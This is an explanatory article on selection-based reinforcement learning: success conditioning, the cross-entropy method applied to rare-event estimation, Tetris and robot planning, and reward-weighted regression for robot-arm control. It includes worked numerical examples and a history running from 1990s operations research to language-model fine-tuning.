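# Selection-based policy improvement before language models

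## How a policy improves by imitating its own best attempts

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives rewards that depend on what it did, and changes its behavior to collect more of them. One of the simplest ways to do this is by selection. The program attempts a task many times, keeps the attempts that went well (or gives them more weight than the rest), and trains itself to imitate them. Its next attempts should be somewhat better on average, and the procedure repeats. Engineers used a forerunner of this method in the 1990s to estimate the odds of rare events in networks. Later versions controlled robots and learned board games, and since 2022 developers have used the method to train language models on text the models wrote themselves.

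### Terms

The *agent* is the program that acts. A *state* is the situation it faces at one moment, and an *action* is a move it can make there. In chess, the state is the position on the board and the action is a legal move. The same terms apply to text, as Russo (2026) explains in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*. The state is everything written so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the only effect of the action is to append that token.

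A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually a probability distribution $\pi(a \mid s)$ over the actions $a$ available in state $s$. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions in one attempt, and the *return* is the total reward along it. Many textbooks define the return with a discount factor that shrinks later rewards. In an example from the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a factor of 0.99 reduces a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps to 0.86. If the only reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and nothing is discounted, the average return is the success rate.

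The *value function* gives the expected return from a state, $V(s)$, or from a state and a first action, $Q(s,a)$, if the agent follows a given policy from then on. Values depend on the policy, so a chess move that leads to a won but difficult endgame has a higher value for a grandmaster than for a beginner. The *advantage* of an action, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, is how much better the action is than the policy's average choice in the same state.

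Two notions from statistics complete the list. *Maximum-likelihood fitting* means choosing the parameters that make the recorded data most probable. For a coin that landed heads 7 times in 10, that gives a heads probability of 0.7, and for a policy stored as a table it likewise gives the observed frequencies. A neural network has no such formula, so training raises the log-probability of the recorded actions step by step, exactly as in training an image classifier. The *KL divergence* measures how far a distribution $p$ is from another, $q$:

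$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when $p$ and $q$ agree and infinite if $q$ rules out something that $p$ allows. It isn't symmetric. Fitting by maximum likelihood picks the available distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the data. *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (De Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005) derives its version of the imitation step by minimizing KL divergence.

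### The loop

1. Sample a batch of attempts from the current policy.
2. Score each attempt.
3. Select the good ones, or give each a weight according to its score.
4. Refit the policy by maximum likelihood on the selected or weighted attempts, then return to step 1.

This loop doesn't require knowing why an attempt succeeded, and the score can come from anything that returns a number, such as a simulator, the result of a game or a test suite. All the learning happens in step 4, which is ordinary supervised learning. Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020) argue in *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data* that many reinforcement-learning algorithms amount to this loop, because they alternate between finding good data and imitating them. Part of the attraction is that supervised learning is generally more stable than reinforcement learning, although they add in a footnote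 that it may lose some of that stability when repeated on data that keep changing.

An agent can improve by imitating its own best attempts because randomness in its policy makes the attempts differ. Some attempts contain better choices than others, and selection shifts probability toward the better choices. If the policy always did the same thing, there would be no alternative choices to select between.

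### Three actions, worked by hand

Suppose a task has a single decision. Action A succeeds with probability 0.2, B with 0.5 and C with 0.8, and the starting policy chooses among them equally. In 300 attempts, the agent tries each action about 100 times and collects about 20, 50 and 80 successes. It then discards the failures and imitates the 150 successes. C accounts for 80 of them, so its new probability is 80/150, or about 0.53. The new probabilities of B and A are about 0.33 and 0.13.

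In the next 300 attempts the agent tries A about 40 times, B 100 times and C 160 times. That yields 8, 50 and 128 successes, 186 in all, for a success rate of 0.62. Three rounds look like this:

| Rounds completed | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
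| 3 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

The rule behind the table is short. Each round multiplies the probability of an action by its success rate and divides by the average success rate, so that the probabilities again add up to one. Imitating only the successes in this way is *success conditioning*, and Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, write the general update as

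$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) = \pi_k(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q_k(s,a)}{V_k(s)}$$

where $k$ counts the rounds. Action B shows what the division does. B succeeds half the time, which is exactly average at the start, so the first round leaves its probability alone. By the second round the average has risen to 0.62, B has become a below-average choice, and it starts to lose ground without having changed at all.

The gains also get smaller. C's odds against B grow by a factor of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 each round, so the policy eventually chooses C almost every time, but the overall success rate takes eight rounds to come within 0.01 of the maximum, 0.8. A general bound that Brun and Sun prove for one-step problems guarantees this within twelve rounds. The pace depends heavily on the gap between the best action and the runner-up. If B succeeded with probability 0.79, the odds of C against B would take about 55 rounds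 to double.

These figures are for batches so large that the observed frequencies match the true ones. Russo proves that in this idealized case a round of success conditioning never lowers the success rate.

### An action the policy never tries

Multiplication cannot raise a probability of zero. Suppose the starting policy splits its choices between A and B and never chooses C, the action that works best. C's probability stays at zero in every round, because zero times its success rate of 0.8 is zero. The policy's success rate climbs from 0.35 to 0.41 to 0.46 and levels off at 0.5, the success rate of B. The actions with more than zero probability are the *support* of the policy. Brun and Sun prove that, for a broad class of problems, repeated success conditioning converges to the best policy within the support of the first one.

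With unlimited samples, an action can grow from a small probability but not from zero. If C starts at 0.001 and A and B share the rest, C overtakes B after fourteen rounds. But a batch of 100 attempts will contain no C about nine times in ten, and a maximum-likelihood fit to such a batch sets C's probability to zero. De Boer and colleagues warn that in their own setting, a probability that reaches 0 or 1 often stays there forever. Neural networks hardly ever output an exact zero, but a probability of one in a billion has nearly the same effect if the budget allows only a million attempts.

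Hard tasks can also leave the policy with nothing to imitate, because every attempt may fail, however varied the attempts are. *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gupta and Reddy, 2019) avoids this problem for tasks in which the agent has to reach a given place or configuration. An attempt that misses its goal still shows how to reach wherever it ended up, so the algorithm relabels each trajectory with that outcome and imitates it under the new label. This requires a task where every ending is a possible goal, so it doesn't help with tasks like theorem proving, where an attempt can end in a wrong proof.

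### Where the methods differ

Four choices separate the best-known versions of the loop.

| Method | Unit of selection | Cutoff or weights | Source of better actions | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method | often whole parameter vectors | cutoff | chance | fresh |
| Reward-weighted regression | trajectories or actions | weights | chance | fresh |
| Expert iteration | single actions | targets from the search | search | fresh |
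| Filtered behavior cloning | trajectories or actions | cutoff | whoever recorded the data | fixed |

The larger the unit of selection, the more good and bad decisions are kept or discarded together. With a small policy, one can sample entire settings of its parameters, run each one and keep the best. De Boer and colleagues advise drawing more samples than there are parameters to estimate, which is infeasible for a network with billions of parameters. Selecting trajectories avoids that problem, but a successful game of fifty moves may include several bad moves, and imitation copies those too. Selecting single actions separates good moves from bad ones better, but it requires a way to judge each action by itself, usually a *critic*, which is a learned estimate of a value or an advantage.

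Cutoffs and weights are equivalent when the reward is always 0 or 1, but they differ when scores are graded. If five attempts return 10, 9, 8, 2 and 1, a cutoff that keeps the top two gives each of them half the influence and ignores the third, which was nearly as good. Weighting by return gives the five attempts 33, 30, 27, 7 and 3 percent of the influence. The cutoff uses only the ranking, so the scale of the rewards doesn't affect it, while the weights depend on the size of every return.

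Better actions can come from luck, as in the worked example, where the agent had to happen upon C. They can also come from a slower, stronger procedure, such as searching ahead through many continuations. The search can select a move to which the policy gave a low probability, and the policy then learns to make that move without the search.

Finally, the data may be fresh in each round or fixed from the start. Fresh data show how the current policy behaves, including its mistakes. A fixed dataset requires no new attempts, which is useful when attempts are dangerous or expensive, but its support stays limited to the behavior of whoever made the recordings because no new attempts are added.

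### Policy gradients and learned values

Two other approaches dominate the textbooks, and the loop is easiest to place by comparison with them.

*Policy-gradient* methods estimate the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the expected return fastest, take a short step in that direction, and then collect new data. REINFORCE, the basic version, raises the log-probability of each sampled trajectory in proportion to its return. Russo shows that when rewards are 0 or 1, the first gradient step of imitation on fresh successes points in the same direction as the REINFORCE step but is longer by a factor of one over the success rate. In the example, where the success rate is 0.5, it is twice as long.

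Imitation and policy-gradient methods diverge at the second step on the same batch. A policy-gradient method then needs new attempts, or a correction for the change in the policy, while imitation keeps training toward the same fixed target, the old policy's successes. This saves substantial resources, because generating and scoring new attempts often takes far more of them than further training on existing ones.

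Policy-gradient methods can also push probability away from bad attempts, which the plain loop simply discards. Discarding them wastes information but makes training more stable. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), a paper on training language models, points out that the objective is bounded above without the negative examples. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so pushing away from a recorded failure can continue indefinitely and wreck the model.

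*Value-based* methods such as Q-learning estimate $Q(s,a)$ and then take the action with the highest estimate. This works better in the three-action task. After the first 300 attempts, the estimated success rates are near 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, so a value-based agent switches to C at once and succeeds 80 percent of the time, while the loop has only reached 62 percent. Brun and Sun likewise call their own convergence rates slow compared with those of standard value-based algorithms.

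In long tasks with neural networks, however, the estimate for one state depends on the estimate for the next, and Q-learning may fail to converge, as *Reinforcement Learning* notes. Imitation without a critic does not rely on such a chain of estimates. Brun and Sun also consider part of its slowness an advantage, because a policy that changes gradually stays random and keeps sampling every supported action. Many practical methods combine the approaches, for instance by using a critic to choose which actions to imitate.

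### From rare events to language models

This approach began in operations research. Plain sampling takes about ten billion simulation runs to estimate the probability of a one-in-a-million event to within 1 percent, as Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn (2013) calculate in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*. In 1997 Reuven Rubinstein published an adaptive algorithm that shifts the sampling distribution until the rare event becomes common, then corrects for the shift. By 1999 Rubinstein had applied the idea to optimization by treating a near-perfect solution as the rare event. Eysenbach and colleagues trace the reweighting of attempts by reward to a separate 1997 paper by Dayan.

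In 2003, Mannor, Rubinstein and Gat applied the cross-entropy method to policy search in *The Cross Entropy method for Fast Policy Search*, using it as a faster alternative to gradient methods on a navigation task and an inventory problem. Peters and Schaal introduced reward-weighted regression for robot control in 2007. Expert iteration followed in 2017, using tree search to find better moves in board games. Work on fixed datasets grew around 2020, and in 2021 the Decision Transformer applied sequence models from language processing to recorded trajectories.

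In 2022, STaR applied this approach to language models by fine-tuning a model on the solutions it had written that reached the right answer. ReST and ReST-EM extended the approach in 2023, and by 2025 the training of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 included a round of imitating successful attempts to stabilize reinforcement learning.

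## The cross-entropy method: keep the top fraction and refit

### Estimating a rare event

Rubinstein's original problem, estimating very small probabilities, already involves every part of the cross-entropy method. In a small example from De Boer and colleagues, five roads of random length connect A to B, with average lengths between 0.1 and 0.4, and the task is to estimate how often the shortest route is 2 or longer. This happens about 13 times in a million. Plain simulation needed 100 million samples, and almost two hours on a computer of the time, to estimate the probability to within about 3 percent.

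A faster way is to simulate a network with longer roads and weight each result by how much more or less probable it would have been in the original network. With these weights the estimate is right on average, but a poor choice of road lengths makes it very noisy. The ideal distribution would generate only the rare cases, in their true proportions, and a single sample would then be enough. But writing down that distribution requires already knowing the probability being estimated. Rubinstein's method therefore uses the nearest distribution of a convenient kind, here one with five adjustable averages, with nearness measured by KL divergence.

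The method needs examples of long routes to fit the five averages, but a batch of 1,000 samples from the original network will usually contain none. So it starts with a lower threshold. It keeps the longest tenth of the batch, here routes of at least 0.575, fits the averages to those and samples again using the new averages. The threshold rises to 1.03 in the second round, then to 1.50 and 1.92, and reaches 2 in the fifth. By then two of the averages have risen from 0.25 and 0.4 to about 1.7 and 1.9, while a third has hardly changed. A final 100,000 samples from this network took three seconds and matched the precision of the 100 million.

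### From estimator to optimizer

The threshold stops at 2 only because the problem specified that value. Without a final value, it keeps rising, and each refit moves the distribution toward higher scores until the samples stop improving. The method then works as an optimizer, where the rare event is sampling a near-perfect solution.

The weights drop out of the calculation here. They corrected for sampling from a distribution other than the original network's, whose averages were properties of the problem. In optimization, the starting distribution is only a first guess, so the samples don't need to be corrected to match it.

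De Boer and colleagues illustrate this with ten hidden bits and a score that counts how many of them a guess gets right. A random guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being perfect. With 50 guesses per round, of which the best five are kept, the score threshold rises from 7 to 9 to 10, and after three rounds the distribution produces only the right answer. In the first round, the probability of a 1 fell from 0.5 to 0.4 for two bits whose correct value was 1. They recovered because their probabilities had not reached zero. Four other bits were already stuck at 0 or 1, all of them correctly. But with five guesses kept, a bit with no effect on the score would get stuck one time in sixteen in the first round. The usual protection is *smoothing*, which sets the new parameters to a weighted average of the fitted values and the old ones. De Boer and colleagues had the best results with a weight of 0.4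 to 0.9 on the fitted values.

### The algorithm for policies

To apply the method to a policy with parameters $\theta$, one keeps a Gaussian distribution over each parameter, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$.

1. Draw $N$ parameter vectors from the Gaussians.
2. Run the policy with each vector and record its return.
3. Keep the best fraction, often 1 to 10 percent. These $m$ vectors are the *elite set*.
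4. Set each $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ to the mean and variance of the elite set, and repeat.

Step 4 looks like a rule of thumb, but it follows from the KL divergence. Walker, Frisch and Hanebeck (2025), in *Sample-Efficient and Smooth Cross-Entropy Method Model Predictive Control Using Deterministic Samples*, give a compact derivation. Let $p$ be the current distribution restricted to vectors above the threshold, and $q$ the new Gaussian. Then

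$$D(p \,\|\, q) = -\int p(\theta) \ln q(\theta)\, d\theta + \int p(\theta) \ln p(\theta)\, d\theta$$

The second term doesn't involve $q$, so only the first matters. That term is the *cross-entropy* of $p$ and $q$, hence the name. The elite set is a sample from $p$, so minimizing the cross-entropy amounts to maximizing the average of $\ln q$ over the elite set, which is a maximum-likelihood fit. For a single parameter with elite values $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_m$, the quantity to maximize is, up to a constant,

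$$-m \ln \sigma - \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{(\theta_i - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\mu$ to zero gives the elite mean, and doing the same for $\sigma$ gives the elite variance:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \theta_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} (\theta_i - \mu)^2$$

The cross-entropy method uses returns only to choose which vectors enter the elite set, so keeping the top fraction optimizes a high quantile of the returns rather than their average.

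A wide starting distribution lets the search find peaks beyond the nearest one. In *The Cross-Entropy Method for Continuous Multi-extremal Optimization*, Kroese, Porotsky and Rubinstein tested the method on a curve with a lower peak at −2 and a higher one at 2, starting from a mean of −6. A method that followed the slope uphill from there would stop at the lower peak. With an initial standard deviation of 100, the cross-entropy method reached the higher one.

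### Mazes and inventories

Mannor and colleagues brought the method to policy search in 2003 in two forms. In the form they used for mazes, the policy was a table with a probability for each direction in each square, and they selected trajectories instead of parameter vectors. The new probability of going left from a square was the share of elite trajectories through that square that had gone left there. But a trajectory that wanders at first and then heads straight for the exit gets a single poor score, so its good moves don't count toward the update. Mannor and colleagues therefore scored each square separately, by the cost from that visit onward, and gave each square its own threshold, which made learning much faster. In a maze of 20 by 20 squares, with 1,000 trajectories per round and the best 3 percent kept, the method converged on the optimal policy within five to ten rounds.

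In the inventory problem, the policy's parameters are the levels to which a shop restocks each product. With seven products, ten runs came within about 0.1 percent of the best known levels, which came from a much slower search, after about 20 rounds and eleven minutes of computing. The method needs no gradient, so it can handle policies with abrupt jumps. Szita and Lőrincz (2007) later used it in *Learning to Play Using Low-Complexity Rule-Based Policies* to pick if-then rules from a large pool for the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man. The resulting policies scored about as well as average human players.

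Mannor and colleagues didn't run a gradient method on either problem, so their experiments show that the approach works on small problems but not that it is faster than gradient-based search.

### Tetris

In Tetris, pieces of seven shapes fall onto a board ten columns wide and twenty rows high. A full row disappears, and the game ends when the pile reaches the top. Most research uses a simplified version, in which the program chooses only a column and an orientation for each piece. The usual program works out the board that would result from each possible placement, rates each board by a weighted sum of features, and picks the placement with the highest rating, so learning to play means finding good weights.

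In *Learning Tetris using the noisy cross-entropy method*, Szita and Lőrincz (2006) tuned 21 weights, one for each feature of the board. The features were the ten column heights, the nine differences between neighboring columns, the maximum height and the number of holes, meaning empty cells with a filled cell above them. Each weight's Gaussian started with mean 0 and variance 100. Each round drew 100 weight vectors, played one game with each, and refit the Gaussians to the best ten. The best controller averaged about 350,000 completed rows per game. Earlier reinforcement-learning methods had reached between 3,200 and 6,800 with essentially the same features, according to the survey of results in *Approximate Dynamic Programming Finally Performs Well in the Game of Tetris* (Gabillon, Ghavamzadeh and Scherrer).

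Szita and Lőrincz got this score with a modified version of the algorithm. Besides the plain version, they tried adding a little extra variance after every refit, either a constant 4 or an amount that started at 5 and fell to zero by round 50. The extra variance helped enormously, and the decreasing schedule produced the record. But they ran each condition only once because the experiments took a month.

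Thiery and Scherrer (2009), in *Improvements on Learning Tetris with Cross Entropy*, wrote a faster simulator and ran each condition ten times:

| Variance added at each refit | Final lines per game, range over ten runs |
|---|---|
| None | 100 to 3,000 |
| Constant 4 | 100,000 to 200,000 |
| Decreasing from 5 to 0 | 5,000 to 250,000 |

The decreasing schedule again gave the best single run, with a score statistically consistent with the original record, but it also gave runs fifty times worse. Constant noise was better on average and far more predictable, and Thiery and Scherrer recommend it to anyone who can do only one run. Szita and Lőrincz could not have seen this because they did only one run per condition.

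### Why the variance disappears too soon

Without added variance, the runs stopped improving after about twenty rounds. Thiery and Scherrer tested whether luck was the cause by playing several games per vector. The standard deviation of a Tetris score is about as large as its average, so one game is a poor measure of a controller. With more games, the search reached its plateau in fewer rounds but didn't produce better controllers.

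Refitting can shrink the variance before the mean has moved far enough. Suppose the return rises steadily with one parameter. The best tenth of a Gaussian sample lies on average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, but its own standard deviation is only 0.41 times the original. Each step is therefore 0.41 times as long as the one before, and all the steps together add up to about three of the initial standard deviations. The search stops there even if the return keeps rising, and even with unlimited samples.

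Small elite sets shrink the variance further. The maximum-likelihood variance of ten samples is on average a tenth too low, so even a weight with no influence on the score loses about a tenth of its variance per round, and after twenty rounds only about an eighth is left. Eventually the 100 controllers in a batch are nearly identical, and it makes little difference which ten are kept. The weights stay where the first few elite sets happened to put them, which would explain why ten runs of the same algorithm ended with scores between 100 and 3,000 lines.

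Adding 4 to the variance keeps every standard deviation at 2 or more, so the mean can always move. This noise may disrupt fine-tuning at the end less in Tetris than elsewhere, because doubling all the weights leaves every choice of placement unchanged but halves the relative size of the noise. The decreasing schedule turns into the plain algorithm at round 50. A run that has found good weights by then can refine them, while a run that hasn't is stuck, which is consistent with the wide range in the table.

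Kroese and colleagues dealt with the same problem by slowing the variance's shrinkage instead of adding noise. Their hard case was the Rosenbrock function, a standard test with a narrow, curved valley. In ten dimensions, ordinary smoothing got stuck near 7.5, though the true minimum is 0, and repeated runs ended at other wrong values. So they gave the newly fitted variance less weight each round. With the settings used in most of their tests, that weight falls from 0.7 in the first round to about 0.29 in the tenth and 0.03 in the hundredth.

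### Better features, and a rival method

The 350,000 lines were still far below the score of the best program written by hand. Pierre Dellacherie had chosen six features and set their weights by trial and error, and his controller averaged 5.2 million lines in the simplified game. It's unlikely that any choice of the 21 weights could have closed the gap. A cross-entropy search can find good weights, but it can't add information that the features leave out. For example, five holes block only one row if they are all in the same row, but five rows if each is in a different one. If the column heights are the same, the 21 features have the same values for both boards, so the controller rates them equally.

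Thiery and Scherrer ran the search with constant noise on Dellacherie's features and got 17 million lines, about three times the score of the hand-picked weights. They then added two features, the depth of the holes and the number of rows with holes. The score rose to 35 million, and the number of rows with holes received the largest of the eight weights. Adding the 21 older features back made no measurable difference. With the same sample size, elite set and constant noise, those 21 features alone had reached at most about 200,000 lines, so the more than hundredfold improvement came from the change in features. Each of these runs took about a month, so they did only one for each set of features.

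Methods that learn a value function did badly at Tetris for a long time. Gabillon and colleagues suspected that good Tetris policies are simpler than their value functions, because a value function has to predict how many lines, possibly millions, will be cleared from a given board, while a policy only has to rank the placements of one piece. Their method, CBMPI, learns both. For each board in a large sample, it scores every placement by playing on for a few moves and adding the estimated value of the resulting board to the lines cleared. It then searches for policy weights that choose placements with high stored scores.

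On the full board, a purely value-based method reached 2,500 lines. CBMPI averaged 21 million over 100 runs, and the cross-entropy method averaged 20 million with the same features. The best CBMPI policy averaged 51 million, a record at the time. The two methods differed more in how much simulation they used. CBMPI used 256 million simulated moves, while the cross-entropy method used 1.7 billion because it has to play new, very long games to score each candidate. However, CBMPI relied on earlier cross-entropy training. Its sample of boards came from games played by Thiery and Scherrer's eight-feature controller, which was produced by the cross-entropy method, and the 256 million moves don't include those used to train that controller.

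### Choosing a robot's next action

In robotics, the method is also used to choose actions while the robot is running. The Gaussian then covers sequences of future actions instead of policy parameters. The robot samples many sequences, predicts their outcomes, rates them and refits the Gaussian to the best sequences. After a few rounds, it carries out the first action of the plan, observes the new state and plans again. Engineers call this *model-predictive control*. Each decision starts with a wide Gaussian, so losing variance too early leads to one mediocre action instead of ruining a whole training run.

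Google's QT-Opt, from 2018, used a search of this kind without predicting sequences. It trained a neural network on about 580,000 real grasp attempts to estimate the value of a proposed arm movement from a camera image. Arm movements are continuous, so the robot couldn't compare all of them and instead used the cross-entropy method to look for one with a high estimated value. It succeeded in 96 percent of its attempts to grasp objects absent from the training data.

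Planning whole sequences takes more computation. Pinneri, Sawant and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning* that one well-known planner from 2018 discarded about 55,000 sampled actions at every step. Their improved version, iCEM, wastes fewer samples. Its most important change is to draw sequences in which neighboring actions resemble each other. The standard method draws the action at each time step independently, so successive pushes tend to cancel out. Thirty random pushes of one unit move an object about 5.5 units on average, while thirty pushes in the same direction move it 30. iCEM also carries some of the elite sequences over to the next round and the next time step, but only 30 percent of them, because reusing all would again shrink the variance too fast.

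Across five simulated tasks, iCEM needed between 2.7 and 22 times fewer samples than the older versions to come within 10 percent of their best score. The gain was largest for a robot hand that had to open a door and got no reward for approaching the handle. With 100 sequences per step, iCEM succeeded 96 percent of the time and the standard planner never succeeded. These tests used the simulator to predict outcomes, which no real robot can do. Pinneri and colleagues also tested iCEM with PlaNet, which learns a predictive model from camera images. On a simulated walking task, iCEM scored 865 with 366 sequences per step. The standard planner scored 710 with the same number and 941 with 10,000. iCEM took 0.044 seconds per decision, about fast enough for real-time control.

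Walker and colleagues then replaced the random samples with evenly spread points, because random points form clusters and leave gaps. They computed the points in advance and shifted and stretched them to fit the current Gaussian. Using the same points in every round made the search converge too early, so they varied them, for example by rotating the whole set. Most of their variants beat iCEM on two simulated tasks, driving an underpowered car up a hill and swinging up a pole on a cart, mainly when samples were few. Most of the resulting movements were also smoother, which matters because jerky commands can damage motors. Both tasks have only one control input, so it is unclear whether the advantage carries over to a robot hand with two dozen joints.

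### Why it doesn't scale to large networks

Pinneri and colleagues plan 30 steps ahead for robots with up to 30 controls, so they optimize at most 900 numbers, regardless of the size of the network that predicts the outcomes. Searching the network's weights would instead mean optimizing one number per weight, so the search would grow with the network.

Each attempt returns one score for all the parameters together, so selection becomes less effective as the number of parameters grows. Suppose $n$ parameters contribute equally and independently to the return. Keeping the best tenth of attempts raises the mean return by 1.75 standard deviations, but shifts the mean of each parameter by only $1.75/\sqrt{n}$ of its own standard deviation. The mean of $m$ elite values also has a random error of about $1/\sqrt{m}$ standard deviations. With 21 parameters and ten elites, the shift is 0.38 and the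 error is 0.32, so selection moves each parameter in roughly the right direction. With a million parameters, the shift is 0.002 and the error is still 0.32, so almost all the movement of any one parameter is chance.

The batch needs about 3.2 samples per parameter to bring the error down to the size of the useful shift. That is 68 samples per round for the 21 Tetris weights, where Szita and Lőrincz used 100, and over three million per round for a network with a million weights. De Boer and colleagues suggest five to ten samples per parameter for one common class of problems. In a large network, smaller batches both slow progress and stop it too early. With ten elites, each weight loses its variance at the same rate whether there are 21 weights or a million, so the weights of a large network stop changing long before they have moved far enough.

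Keeping only one variance per parameter also leaves out how parameters work together. Recording this requires a covariance for every pair, which adds 210 numbers for 21 weights and about 500 billion for a million.

Selecting trajectories, as Mannor and colleagues did in the maze, avoids most of this. A trajectory records which action the agent took in each state, and the gradient of that action's log-probability gives a direction of change for every weight in the network. The batch size then depends on how hard it is to tell good behavior from bad, rather than on the number of weights.

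## Reward-weighted regression: count every attempt by its reward

Unlike the cross-entropy method, reward-weighted regression keeps every attempt and weights each in proportion to its return. The idea goes back to a procedure Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 1989 that changed parameters without following a gradient. In *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1997) identified conditions under which every update raises the average return, even if the parameters change a lot. An ordinary gradient step has no such guarantee, because a gradient describes only the effect of small changes.

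### Reward as a probability of success

Suppose no return is negative, and divide all returns by a number large enough to bring them between 0 and 1. A trajectory $\tau$ with a return of 0.3 can then stand for an attempt that succeeds with probability 0.3, and the average return becomes a success rate:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau)$$

Here $p_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability that the policy with parameters $\theta$ produces the trajectory $\tau$. By Bayes' rule, the share of $\tau$ among the successes is $q(\tau) = p_\theta(\tau) R(\tau) / J(\theta)$.

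The aim is to find new parameters $\theta'$ with a higher success rate. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ gives

$$\ln J(\theta') = \ln \sum_\tau q(\tau)\, \frac{p_{\theta'}(\tau) R(\tau)}{q(\tau)} \;\ge\; \sum_\tau q(\tau) \ln \frac{p_{\theta'}(\tau) R(\tau)}{q(\tau)}$$

The second step uses Jensen's inequality, which for logarithms means that the log of an average is never smaller than the average of the logs. For example, the average of 1 and 9 is 5, and the log of 5 is 1.61, while the average of their logs is 1.10. The right-hand side is therefore a lower bound on $\ln J(\theta')$. The two sides are equal at the current parameters, because every fraction in the sum is then $J(\theta)$. So if $\theta'$ raises the bound, it raises $\ln J$ by at least as much.

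Most of the bound doesn't depend on $\theta'$. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's responses, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The environment's part is the same for every $\theta'$, so the method doesn't need to know it. For $n$ attempts sampled from the current policy, what remains is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \arg\max_{\theta'} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{R_i}{\sum_j R_j} \sum_t \ln \pi_{\theta'}(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})$$

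Reward-weighted regression is a maximum-likelihood fit that weights each attempt by its share of the total return. The constant used to scale the returns initially cancels out. If every return is 0 or 1, the fit is the same as success conditioning.

In the earlier three-action task, with unlimited samples, the bound guarantees that the first update raises the overall success rate from 0.5 to at least 0.57. The rate actually rose to 0.62.

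Statisticians call this alternation *expectation-maximization*, a standard way to fit a model when part of the data is missing. The first step uses the current policy to infer which trajectories probably produced the successes, and the second refits the policy to those trajectories. Unlike a gradient method, expectation-maximization has no step size to tune.

### Motor commands for a robot arm

The word "regression" is most apt when actions are numbers. Suppose an arm tries forces of 1, 2 and 3 in the same state and earns rewards of 1, 3 and 0. If the policy is a Gaussian, the weighted fit moves its mean to the weighted average of the forces, (1 × 1 + 3 × 2)/4 = 1.75. If the mean depends on the state, the fit becomes weighted least squares, which has an exact solution.

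Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, introduced the method under this name. They wanted to find motor commands that move a robot's hand along a given path. An arm with seven joints has more freedom than this requires, so infinitely many combinations of commands produce the same hand movement. Existing formulas gave the combination with the least effort, but they need an accurate physical model of the arm, and small errors in the model can make the arm's movement unstable. Peters and Schaal instead learned the commands from experience, giving each command a lower reward the more effort it took.

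Regression averages good actions, and the average of two good actions can be a bad one. For example, a hand can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but the average of those two paths runs into it. To avoid this, Peters and Schaal divided the arm's positions and speeds into small regions, each with its own linear controller. Within a region, the hand's acceleration depends almost linearly on the commands, so if several commands produce the desired acceleration, their average does too.

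A second difficulty was that the weights have to be positive, but effort has no upper limit, so the rewards could be arbitrarily negative. Peters and Schaal gave a command with cost $c$ a weight proportional to $e^{-\tau c}$ and reset $\tau$ in every round to one over the weighted average cost. As costs fall, $\tau$ rises, so small differences between good commands still affect their weights. On a toy problem with one state variable and one action, learning was four times faster with this adjustment than with a fixed $\tau$.

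In tests of the method, two simulated arms first moved at random to collect initial data. After about two hours of practice, the three-joint arm's commands nearly matched the optimal ones given by the formula. The seven-joint arm practiced for about six hours and followed its path almost as accurately, but its commands were further from the optimum.

### Ball-in-a-cup

In that task, each command got its own reward immediately. *Policy search for motor primitives in robotics* (Kober and Peters, 2010) extended the method to whole movements, where the reward may come only at the end. Its algorithm is called PoWER, for "policy learning by weighting exploration with the returns".

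The main change was in how the robot varies its attempts. Independent noise on every command mostly cancels out over a movement, the same problem that iCEM later addressed in planning. It also strains the motors and makes the updates noisier the longer the movement lasts. PoWER instead perturbs the parameters that shape the movement, so each attempt is a smooth variation on the last one. If a perturbation $\varepsilon_i$ stays the same throughout attempt $i$ and only the final reward $R_i$ counts, the update is

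$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{\sum_i R_i\, \varepsilon_i}{\sum_i R_i}$$

In PoWER, a perturbation with a reward of 0.9 has nine times the influence of one with a reward of 0.1. PoWER also reuses old attempts so that it needs fewer new ones. In practice, Kober and Peters kept only the best old attempts, roughly as many as there were parameters, so their version combines weights with a cutoff.

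The hardest test was a children's game in which a ball hangs from a cup on a 40-centimeter string and the player has to swing it up and catch it in the cup. The robot, a Barrett WAM arm, had seven joints. A person first guided the arm through the movement once by hand, which took about three seconds. The robot stored the movement as *motor primitives*, equations that generate a smooth motion for each joint, with adjustable weights that change the motion at different moments. Each joint had 31 weights, for a total of 217. With fewer weights, the copied movement didn't lift the ball above the rim, and the robot got no useful reward to learn from.

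The copy alone missed the cup by several centimeters. Two cameras tracked the ball, and the reward was $e^{-100 d^2}$, where $d$ is the horizontal distance in meters between the ball and the center of the cup as the ball falls past the rim. A perfect catch earns 1, a miss of 10 centimeters earns 0.37, and a miss of 20 centimeters earns 0.02. The reward counts the distance only when the ball is falling because otherwise the robot could have learned to hit the bottom of the cup with the ball, which brings the ball close to the cup but never into it.

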